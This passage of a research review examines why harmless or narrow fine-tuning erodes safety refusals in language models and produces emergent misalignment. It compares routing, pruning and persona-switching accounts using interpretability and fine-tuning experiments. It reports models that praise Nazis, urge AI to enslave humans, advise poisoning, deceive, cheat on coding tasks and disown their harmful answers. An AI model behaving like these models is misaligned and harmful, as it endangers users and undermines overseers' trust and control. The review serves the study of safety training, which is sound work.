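Here $z_{\ell,t}$ is the score of word $t$, $R$ is a set of words typical of refusals, and $C$ is a set typical of compliance. A positive margin means that the refusal words score higher than the compliance words. In the version of the model with 10,000 safety examples, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score climbed earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. This is the paper's clearest evidence against deletion, because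 the refusal score should not have kept rising if fine-tuning had removed the mechanism that produces refusals.

The logit lens only reads activations, so for the fourth measurement Guo and colleagues changed them. They ran the same harmful prompt through the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version, copied the activations after one layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, and let the remaining layers run. Copying them after the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost margin. Copying in the opposite direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

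The 96.9% figure is less informative than it looks because copying the last layer's activations copies nearly the whole decision. The model then only rescales them and turns them into word scores. The results for earlier layers matter more. If fine-tuning had done its damage early in the network, healthy activations from a middle layer should have repaired most of the margin. Instead, the effect grew with depth and was largest at the end. This suggests that the late layers do much of the overriding, but the swap changed only one position in the text, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's activations for the rest of the prompt.

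### Whether the model still recognises harm

Routing failure requires that the activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a rising score for refusal words doesn't show that they do. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides a way to test this. It reports that steering along one direction makes a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along another tends to produce refusals without changing that judgement.

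*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar pair of directions in Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, the activations moved a long way towards compliance but only slightly towards the harmless side. Plots of the activations also showed harmful and harmless prompts remaining clearly separate. These results favour routing failure over deletion, although a plot is a rough test and distances along two different directions are not strictly comparable.

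Like Guo and colleagues, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning doesn't erase safety behaviours. It describes them as shifting to less influential parts of the weights, which isn't obviously the same mechanism that Guo and colleagues propose.

### Restoring refusals

Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune. After a much longer fine-tune on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples did the same. In the Llama version with 256 safety examples, the longer fine-tune had also reduced MMLU from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the same 50 examples raised it only to 32.7%. Refusals returned while the general knowledge score stayed close to chance, which suggests that the two losses were of different kinds.

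Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without training, by starting each answer with an apology. This reduced harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one of the two safety-trained versions of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. They argue that an apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been there. This evidence seems weaker than the rest, because a refusal is the natural way to continue an apology whether or not the request is harmful.

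Quick recovery could also mean that refusing is easy to learn from scratch. Giving the same ten examples to a model that never had safety training would help settle this. Another problem is that a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Safety training carries this risk, since Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) found in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests.

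### Whether only refusals change

A defender of persona switching could explain the collapse as a switch to an obedient character that complies with everything. A switch to a villain seems unlikely, since nothing in Alpaca suggests malice. The speed of the collapse alone doesn't rule out the obedient character. Raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.857 multiplies its odds by about 6,000, but over 100 examples, each would need to be only about 1.09 times as likely under the obedient character as under the Assistant. Plain answers without caveats might provide that much evidence.

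Ruling this out would require knowing what happened to the model's other values. Guo and colleagues measured refusals and general ability, but not honesty or care for users. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) provides some relevant numbers from three models fine-tuned on Dolly, comparing ways of protecting refusals. One method, A-GEM, stores safety examples and corrects updates that would make the model worse on them. Another, weight averaging, blends each update with earlier weights to keep the model closer to the original. Kim and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

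| Model | Method | Harmful compliance | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 32.6 |
| Llama 7B | A-GEM | 0.6% | 34.4 |
| Llama 7B | weight averaging | 2.5% | 49.4 |
| Qwen 3B | ordinary fine-tuning | 63.5% | 32.5 |
| Qwen 3B | A-GEM | 2.5% | 41.6 |
| Qwen 3B | weight averaging | 3.1% | 65.6 |
| Phi 3B | ordinary fine-tuning | 49.0% | 37.3 |
| Phi 3B | A-GEM | 4.6% | 45.2 |
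| Phi 3B | weight averaging | 1.5% | 62.2 |

Both methods protected refusals, but truthfulness was much higher with weight averaging. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning probably damages more than refusals, so the loss is broader than the routing account suggests. But keeping refusals intact did little for truthfulness, which is some evidence against any explanation in which one change of character controls both. TruthfulQA partly tests knowledge, so these results are at best suggestive evidence about honesty.

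Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a model's weights. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while general helpfulness declined only slowly. Random noise doesn't imply any character, so a model can apparently lose its refusals without being given evidence for a new persona.

### Training settings and longer runs

Kim and colleagues mainly argue that the loss of refusals comes largely from poor training settings. They reduced harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly from 16% to about 5% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, with no loss in their measure of helpfulness. Training on another instruction dataset, ORCA, caused almost no harmful compliance even without these adjustments. Qi and colleagues had already noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage.

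This casts doubt on how general the collapse is more than on the mechanism. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, the highest of the three that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2, and a gentler run might have preserved many more refusals. Mild settings could also explain why Domingues and colleagues found almost no losses in their harmless controls, which they trained with LoRA for one pass at a fifth of that rate. But better settings did not fully solve the problem in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen still complied with 13% of harmful requests after tuning and Phi with 18%.

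LoRA helped in the experiments of Guo and colleagues too, but it helped less as training went on. The three Llama versions complied with 2% to 25% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 31% to 59% after 5,000. A second method, ASAM, favours solutions where small weight changes have little effect. Guo and colleagues describe it as protective in short runs, but the benefit was mostly in Qwen, since Llama still complied with 42% to 78% of harmful requests after 100 examples.

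When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples, its MMLU score fell to between 28% and 31%. A broken route to refusal can't explain a model losing most of its general knowledge, and they attribute these larger losses to catastrophic forgetting. Routing failure therefore mainly explains what happens early in training.

The collapse doesn't seem to depend on one method of safety training. The extra training in the main experiments used example refusals, but Guo and colleagues repeated the test on a Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 67% after 100 examples and was 68% after 5,000. They did not test safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both model families were small by current standards, at seven and eight billion weights, so it's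 unclear how far the result applies to the largest models.

### Harmful training data

The evidence that representations survive is more mixed when the training data are harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that in five models trained on harmful coding examples, the activation directions related to harmfulness had turned by an average of 54.4 degrees. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly reports that harmful requests activate safety-related directions less and less as harmful training continues. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that training models to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on their internal judgement of harm.

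These results may be compatible, because a direction can rotate substantially and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But if fine-tuning on harmful data does change how a model represents harm, it damages more than routing, and a few example refusals may not be enough to repair the damage.

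## How narrow training can change a model's overall character

Fine-tuning on harmful data can do much more than weaken refusals. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), models trained to write unsafe code also began to praise Nazis. The study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, gave the effect its name and is the starting point for most arguments for persona switching.

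### The insecure-code experiment

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw and doesn't mention it. Nothing in the data labels the code as insecure. The main model was GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time. After fine-tuning, it wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*.

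Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what to do when bored or how to make a quick buck. On eight of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes one answer that called for AI to enslave humans and another that advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

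The 20% figure somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers picked those eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. Even on the selected questions, four in five answers were normal, so the training did not simply replace the Assistant with a villain.

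Misalignment also depended on the amount of data and the size of the model. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the prompt asked for code.

### What the controls rule out

The first control kept the users' requests and replaced the insecure code with secure code. Models trained on it gave essentially no misaligned answers. This rules out every cause that the two datasets share, such as the coding format. It is also strong evidence against component pruning through disuse, which predicts equal damage from both datasets.

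In the second control, the assistant's answers stayed the same, but the users asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. GPT-4o trained on this version showed no misalignment. Persona switching predicts this large difference between models trained on the same flawed code.

*Conditional misalignment* later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same educational data did become misaligned when test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Asking for the bad code had apparently limited where the bad behaviour appeared but not fully prevented it. This counts somewhat against the simplest persona account, since bad code written for an innocent request should not be evidence of a villainous persona in any context.

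A defender of component pruning could still argue that the educational data did less damage because it caused less interference. Insecure code is less surprising when the user has asked for it, so training on it should change the weights less and overwrite less. But interference doesn't so easily explain the kind of damage that occurred. A model with overwritten values should become careless or erratic, whereas the answers from the model trained on unrequested insecure code included the unsolicited claim that AIs should rule the world.

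The third comparison was with a "jailbroken" model, which the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests. It rarely gave malicious answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often, including one for a napalm recipe, yet it did worse on tests of deception and truthfulness, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports. A model can therefore become broadly malicious while keeping most of its refusals, and losing them doesn't necessarily make it malicious.

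Persona switching between only two characters has trouble explaining this contrast, because it would keep the ratio of lost refusals to other losses fixed. The persona account needs at least one more character, such as the obedient expert. Component pruning can explain the contrast without any addition, since one dataset could have damaged refusal and the other something else. Pruning explains this contrast better than it explains the first two controls.

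### How widely the result holds

Costa and Vicente repeated the secure and insecure fine-tunes in four model families. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

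Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the score in every model family. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered it in the two Qwen models, and in Qwen3 the drop was about a third as large as after insecure code.

Smaller models often don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models and had them complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the writer would do after a betrayal. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if training on insecure code made its completions significantly worse than training on secure code did. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, met this standard in both training runs. Three other models met it in one run, and the remaining seven never did.

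Other kinds of training data produce malicious answers more often than code does. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

### Training data as evidence about a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains these results by treating training as a kind of inference, in which each example is evidence about which of the model's characters the Assistant is. Each example raises the probability of characters who would probably give that answer to that prompt and lowers the probability of the rest. The model then uses these updated probabilities to answer unrelated questions too. For example, someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's code is more likely than a typical assistant to be malicious or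 subversive, and such people also tend to give bad marriage advice.

Bayes' rule makes the update exact. If character $k$ has weight $p_k$ and would give the training answer with probability $L_k$, its new weight is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k L_k}{\sum_j p_j L_j}$$

In this invented example, the training answer is insecure code with no warning, given to a user who asked for ordinary code.

| Character | Starting weight | Probability of the answer | Weight after one example | Weight after three examples |
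|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent assistant | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| Careless coder | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Malicious coder | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

After one example, the malicious coder's weight is (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.60) = 0.006/0.037 ≈ 0.16. Carelessness is a better explanation than malice at first, because careless coders are more common. Malice becomes the better explanation by the third example, because a careless coder would sometimes have written secure code. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally willing to write it, the weights would not have changed.

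In the example, the malicious coder has over 99% of the weight after ten examples, whereas GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 and still gave normal answers to most questions. Evans, one of the experiment's leaders, gives a looser version in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, in which each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious because that makes the insecure code slightly more probable. Evans also reports that base models became misaligned after the same training, when the test questions imitated the format of the training prompts. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the training merely eroded earlier safety training, because base models have had none.

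Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are important to how assistants behave, but they leave open whether personas explain all of that behavior. Post-training might also give the model goals separate from those of any character it plays. At one extreme, the model would have alien aims and play the Assistant only when it is useful. At the other, it would have no aims and would run the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, even if none of the characters cares about engagement.

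One of their experiments suggests that the purest operating-system view is wrong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task the model usually prefers and a harmful one, and let the model continue the user's side of the conversation. In one version, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1%. In most versions, the base model gave each outcome about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote even when it was writing as the user. If influences like this are common, the profile of the Assistant's character won't fully predict which values survive training.

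### Why a general change is easier to learn

Evans points out that the inference account does not explain why the Assistant becomes malicious everywhere. A model could predict the training data well with an Assistant that is malicious only when someone asks for code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on optimisation. They compared a general solution, in which the model gives bad answers on any subject, with a narrow one, in which it does so only on the subject of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. They had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects to get the narrow one. The general solution reached a lower training loss for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the weights raised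 its loss less.

A model with two adjustable numbers shows why generality can be cheap. Let $u$ be a change that makes answers worse on every subject, and $v$ a change that acts only through a signal that the subject is medicine. If that signal has strength $a$, the total badness of a medical answer is

$$s = u + av$$

Suppose the training data are all bad medical answers, which require $s = 1$, and that $a = 0.5$. A purely narrow solution needs $v = 2$, while a purely general one needs only $u = 1$. Gradient descent from zero changes $u$ twice as fast as $v$ and stops at $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.4$. Medical answers then have a badness of 1, and all others have a badness of 0.8 because the training data contain no examples that discourage bad answers on other subjects.

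The toy model also suggests why insecure code is a weak cause of broad misalignment. Coding prompts look very different from ordinary conversation, so the signal that marks them may be strong. With $a = 3$, the same training leaves a badness of only 0.1 outside the training subject. Evans reports that the real models similarly gave more misaligned answers when the test questions imitated the coding prompts.

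Adding good examples from other subjects should push $u$ towards zero and leave only the narrow solution. *Conditional misalignment* did roughly this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. The rate rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer to be formatted as a Python string. A small share of good data was apparently enough to confine most of the bad behaviour to prompts that looked like code.

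*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests whether fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice can produce a less harmful solution without an added penalty or new data. The runs differed in how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another unless its training loss was also higher. This fits the claim that the general solution is the easy one to find, though the result covers only one model and one dataset.

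The timing of misalignment fits less well with the idea that becoming generally malicious is the easiest way to learn to write insecure code. If that were true, the malice should have appeared along with the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training, and in the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the last copy without a significant problem had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned all of it by step 8 of 40. Evans, by contrast, reports that the gap between the secure and insecure models was visible very early in training.

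Part of this disagreement may come from measurement. Evans looked at log probabilities as well as rates, and an increase in a character's weight from one in a million to one in a thousand shows up clearly on a log scale but produces almost no bad answers. But once a model has learned the task, further training should change it little, and neither account clearly explains why most of the misalignment would come after that point.

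### How the two accounts fit together

The inference and optimisation accounts are compatible, and they can even share the same mathematics. Suppose training minimises the total loss $L$ on the data plus a cost for large weight changes:

$$L(\Delta\theta) + \lambda \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

When $L$ is the negative log-probability of the training answers, this is the same as maximising

$$e^{-L(\Delta\theta)} \times e^{-\lambda \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2}$$

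The first factor is the probability of the data, and the second acts as the starting weight in Bayes' rule. A solution that needs only a small change to the model therefore behaves like a character with a high starting weight. Fine-tuning doesn't always include an explicit penalty for large changes, but gradient descent from the existing parameters tends to find nearby solutions anyway.

The persona account can explain why fine-tuning reaches the general solution so easily. Human writing contains many people who are malicious in general and very few who are malicious only about medicine. A model that has learned to imitate people already has most of what it needs to imitate the first kind, but would have to learn more to imitate the second.

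However, the optimisation account would work just as well if pre-training had taught the model a general difference between good and bad answers that wasn't tied to any character. The experiments of Soligo and colleagues therefore support a broad change but don't show that it is a switch of character. Showing a switch would require the new behaviour to match the specific character that the data imply.

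### Data that imply a character

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared data that display a character with data that merely contain wrong advice. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one or one that makes up facts. Then they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The evil answers made both models much more misaligned, while an existing dataset of incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, fell after the incorrect advice but hardly changed after the evil answers, so the misalignment wasn't a side effect of damage to the model.

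The comparison between evil and incorrect answers is not a fair test of character, though, because the instructions to GPT-5 called for overt malice and a focus on causing suffering, which also gave the evil dataset far more harmful content. The results for all three characters are more useful because the questions came from the same subjects each time, and each model displayed its own character's trait in subjects it had not trained on. Sycophancy and invention carried over more strongly than evil did. A general loss of values would not explain why the three datasets produced different traits.

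Harmless data can have a similar effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on biographical details that were individually harmless but together matched a notorious historical figure. The models then took on that figure's character more broadly. Training on old-fashioned bird names made a model answer other questions as if it were still the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Component pruning explains little about these cases, because nothing in the data conflicts with a value and the models acquired new behavior.

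Good examples should be able to imply a good character if bad examples can imply a bad one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested this on a version of Mistral 7B that had helpfulness training but no safety training. They wrote four sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological (based on moral duties), virtue-based, and one for an assistant subordinate to humans. For each set, another model revised harmful answers to fit the principles, and the researchers fine-tuned the Mistral model on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The revised answers covered only harassment for some models and only illegal acts for others.

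Narrow training of both kinds made the models safer across a broad benchmark, including in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the data, such as weapons for the harassment models. That result alone could come from a general habit of refusing, without any change in character. But the models also tended to endorse statements that matched their principles. For example, a model trained on consequentialist answers about one kind of request agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones. The revised answers may have contained some of each theory's language, so the models could have picked up a vocabulary as much as an outlook. The strength of the effect also varied between the four sets of principles.

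One result only partly fits the inference account. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, as expected if bad answers imply a worse character. But the upvoted answers also caused broad misalignment. Popular chemistry answers don't obviously imply a bad character, so some of the damage probably came from fine-tuning itself.

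### Training a model to contradict what it knows

A false statement suggests dishonesty if the speaker knows it is false, but not if the speaker is mistaken. If training works like inference about character, false answers should do more harm when the model has learned that they are false. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowingly Wrong*, using data with no harmful content.

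In one experiment, researchers had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then repeatedly rewrite them to be more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. An answer at the lowest level places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level. With mathematics answers as training data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to more than 60% at the highest. In all four subjects, misalignment was greater when the original model had assigned the training answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones, with correlations above 0.8 on questions from the insecure-code study. Models trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the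 base rate.

The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but they still assigned more probability to the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Training had changed their written answers more than their ability to identify correct ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

The first experiment can't separate the effect of knowing falsehood from the effect of absurdity. Placing the Eiffel Tower in the sea sounds like trolling, whereas placing it in Madrid may only be confusion. But the model also assigns lower probability to the more absurd answers, so training on them could cause larger weight changes. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, refusals had already disappeared at the lowest level of wrongness, while broader misalignment kept growing with each level. These look like two separate effects, one caused by almost any fine-tuning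 and the other by what the data imply.

In a second experiment, the researchers made two datasets for each of 12 recent events, both asserting the same false outcome. For one dataset, the researchers told the model that wrote the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit it. For the other, its instructions described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the two datasets differed only in their answers. Training on the coherent-world answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

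The measure of belief was a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations how strongly the model represents a statement as true. The further the true outcome still scored above the false one after training, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation was 0.96 for the instructed falsehoods and 0.80 for the coherent ones, after leaving out one exceptional case about Pluto. The inference account predicts this if the first kind of training makes the Assistant a liar and the second makes it misinformed. Screening the datasets with persona vectors did not reveal which would do more harm, and ordinary content filters flagged at most 2.2% of the false examples.

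The probe results from the two experiments conflict, however. In the first, more absurd training answers caused more misalignment, but those answers were harder to distinguish from the truth with the probe after training. In the second, misalignment was greatest when the probe could still distinguish them easily. The first experiment's multiple-choice results support the idea of a persistent inconsistency, but its probe results are evidence against it. The finding that framing matters seems better supported than the explanation based on what the model believes.

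### When the character doesn't hold together

If narrow training changes a model's overall character, the change should show in more than one kind of task. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets, then gave each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled. They also asked 350 sensitive questions ten times each and counted how many drew at least one harmful answer.

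| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

All six models acted badly. The first three described themselves accordingly, while the other three described themselves as aligned and disowned their bad answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if the answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

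A defender of persona switching could reply that a deceitful character would claim to be good. But the bad medical advice was also deceptive, and the model trained on it chose the misaligned description almost every time. The result may also depend on the model, since Betley and colleagues' insecure-code version of GPT-4o rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour but not those behind self-description. Their preliminary analysis of activations supports this, since it found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description are nearly orthogonal. If so, training can change what a character does without changing what it says about itself. The persona account would then have to include another character, such as a villain who sincerely believes he is good.

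## Internal features that carry the change of character

If fine-tuning shifts a model towards a different character, a matching change should appear in its activations. Researchers test for that change in three ways, some of which support stronger conclusions than others.

Correlation is the weakest. If activity along some direction rises in misaligned models but not in aligned ones, it is a useful warning sign, but it could be a by-product of the real cause. Steering tests for a cause by adding the direction to the activations:

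$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at one position in the text, $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $c$ is the strength of the push. If the push makes a well-behaved model misbehave, the direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour. That doesn't show that fine-tuning causes it the same way, especially since the researcher chooses $c$.

Removal deletes whatever part of the internal state lies along the direction:

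$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

If $h$ has a component of 3 along $\hat{v}$, removing the direction sets that component to 0 and leaves the rest of $h$ the same. If a misaligned model then behaves well, its bad behaviour must have depended on the direction. But removal may also destroy something else the behaviour needed, such as the ability to give wrong answers. Steering and removal both need a random direction as a control, because a large enough disturbance changes behaviour whatever its direction.

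### Features that become more active

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched GPT-4o for such directions without deciding in advance what they should represent. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on wrong answers about eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of a middle layer into 2.1 million features. They then ran the models on 44 open questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen after the fine-tuning. Finally, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while at least 90% of the answers stayed coherent.

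Feature 10, the strongest of the ten, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. In chat data, it is also active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

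The rise in feature 10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, partly because the researchers had looked for features that rose after bad training. But they ranked the features on only nine of the misaligned models, and the separation also held for models trained on subtler errors.

When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, feature 10 became more active with as little as 5% bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Persona switching explains this gap well, because a character's weight can grow many times over and still be too small to affect a sample of answers. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding problems and had become more deceptive, even though it scored 0% on the misalignment test.

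Reinforcement learning on wrong answers also made o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, broadly misaligned. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each one, which contains much less information than a written example. Because so little information was enough, the result suggests that the bad behaviour was already easy for the model to reach. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as another persona, such as a "bad boy". This evidence is also correlational, but it comes from the model's own text and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature.

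These experiments fit an explanation with several bad personas better than one with a single bad persona. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtle errors had a more active "understatement" feature. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

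The persona-switching explanation is harder to refute when it allows more personas. Measuring feature activity partly solves this problem, because it estimates how much each persona contributes without fitting that estimate to the behaviour being explained. So far, Wang and colleagues have found that feature activity only partly predicts which bad behaviours a model will show.

### Persona vectors

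A persona vector starts from a named trait instead of a search. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe a version of it. To find a vector for evil, they have the model answer 20 questions under five differently worded instructions to be evil, which gives 100 answers. They do the same with instructions to be harmless. Another model judges the answers, and only coherent answers that show the intended trait count. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

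$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, the more of that trait the model tended to show afterwards. They also used the vectors to predict a dataset's effect before training, by measuring how much further along the vector the dataset's answers lay than the model's own answers to the same questions. If the training answers average 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 2, the difference of 3 predicts an increase in sycophancy.

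Both results are correlations, and the prediction sometimes fails, as it did on the two sets of false answers that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared.

The method also provides a causal test during training, called preventative steering. Researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains, then remove it. This can reduce how much of the trait the model learns. For example, if the training answers require a trait level of 1 and steering supplies 0.8, training only has to change the weights enough to supply the other 0.2, which is all that remains when the steering stops.

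In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on harmless data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. A model can't easily tell new facts from invented ones, so it could learn the facts or learn to be an assistant that states things it isn't sure of. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level and gave 79% accuracy. Subtracting the vector after training controlled hallucination equally well but reduced accuracy to 37%.

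Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) had less success in an independent audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, and even with the strongest steering, every model's hallucination score stayed at 70% or higher. They steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain some of the difference.

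The same steering affected refusals much more. The table shows how often each model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | Trained without steering | Trained with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Much of this was probably a reversal of damage from the hallucination data, since Llama gave in only 8% of the time after training on sycophancy data. The Qwen models improved less on XSTest, another safety test, and steering with the sycophancy vector had small effects that differed between tests. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, the results are some evidence against a strict version of component pruning, in which hallucination and refusal depend on separate components. They also show that a vector named after one trait can affect another value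 more than it affects that trait.

Persona switching requires the characters to exist before fine-tuning, and there is good evidence that at least some of their traits do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for character traits from copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved throughout pre-training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. But the vectors changed as pre-training continued, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The evil vector reached full strength early, while humour barely emerged by the end. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

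However, a vector for evil shows only that a model represents that trait. A persona switch also requires evil to come with the other traits of a particular character. The audit *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that traits do not combine independently, but it leaves open whether the relations between them survive fine-tuning.

### A subspace that exists before the bad training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf chose directions without using misaligned models. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training. The model generated an answer once, then processed that answer after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

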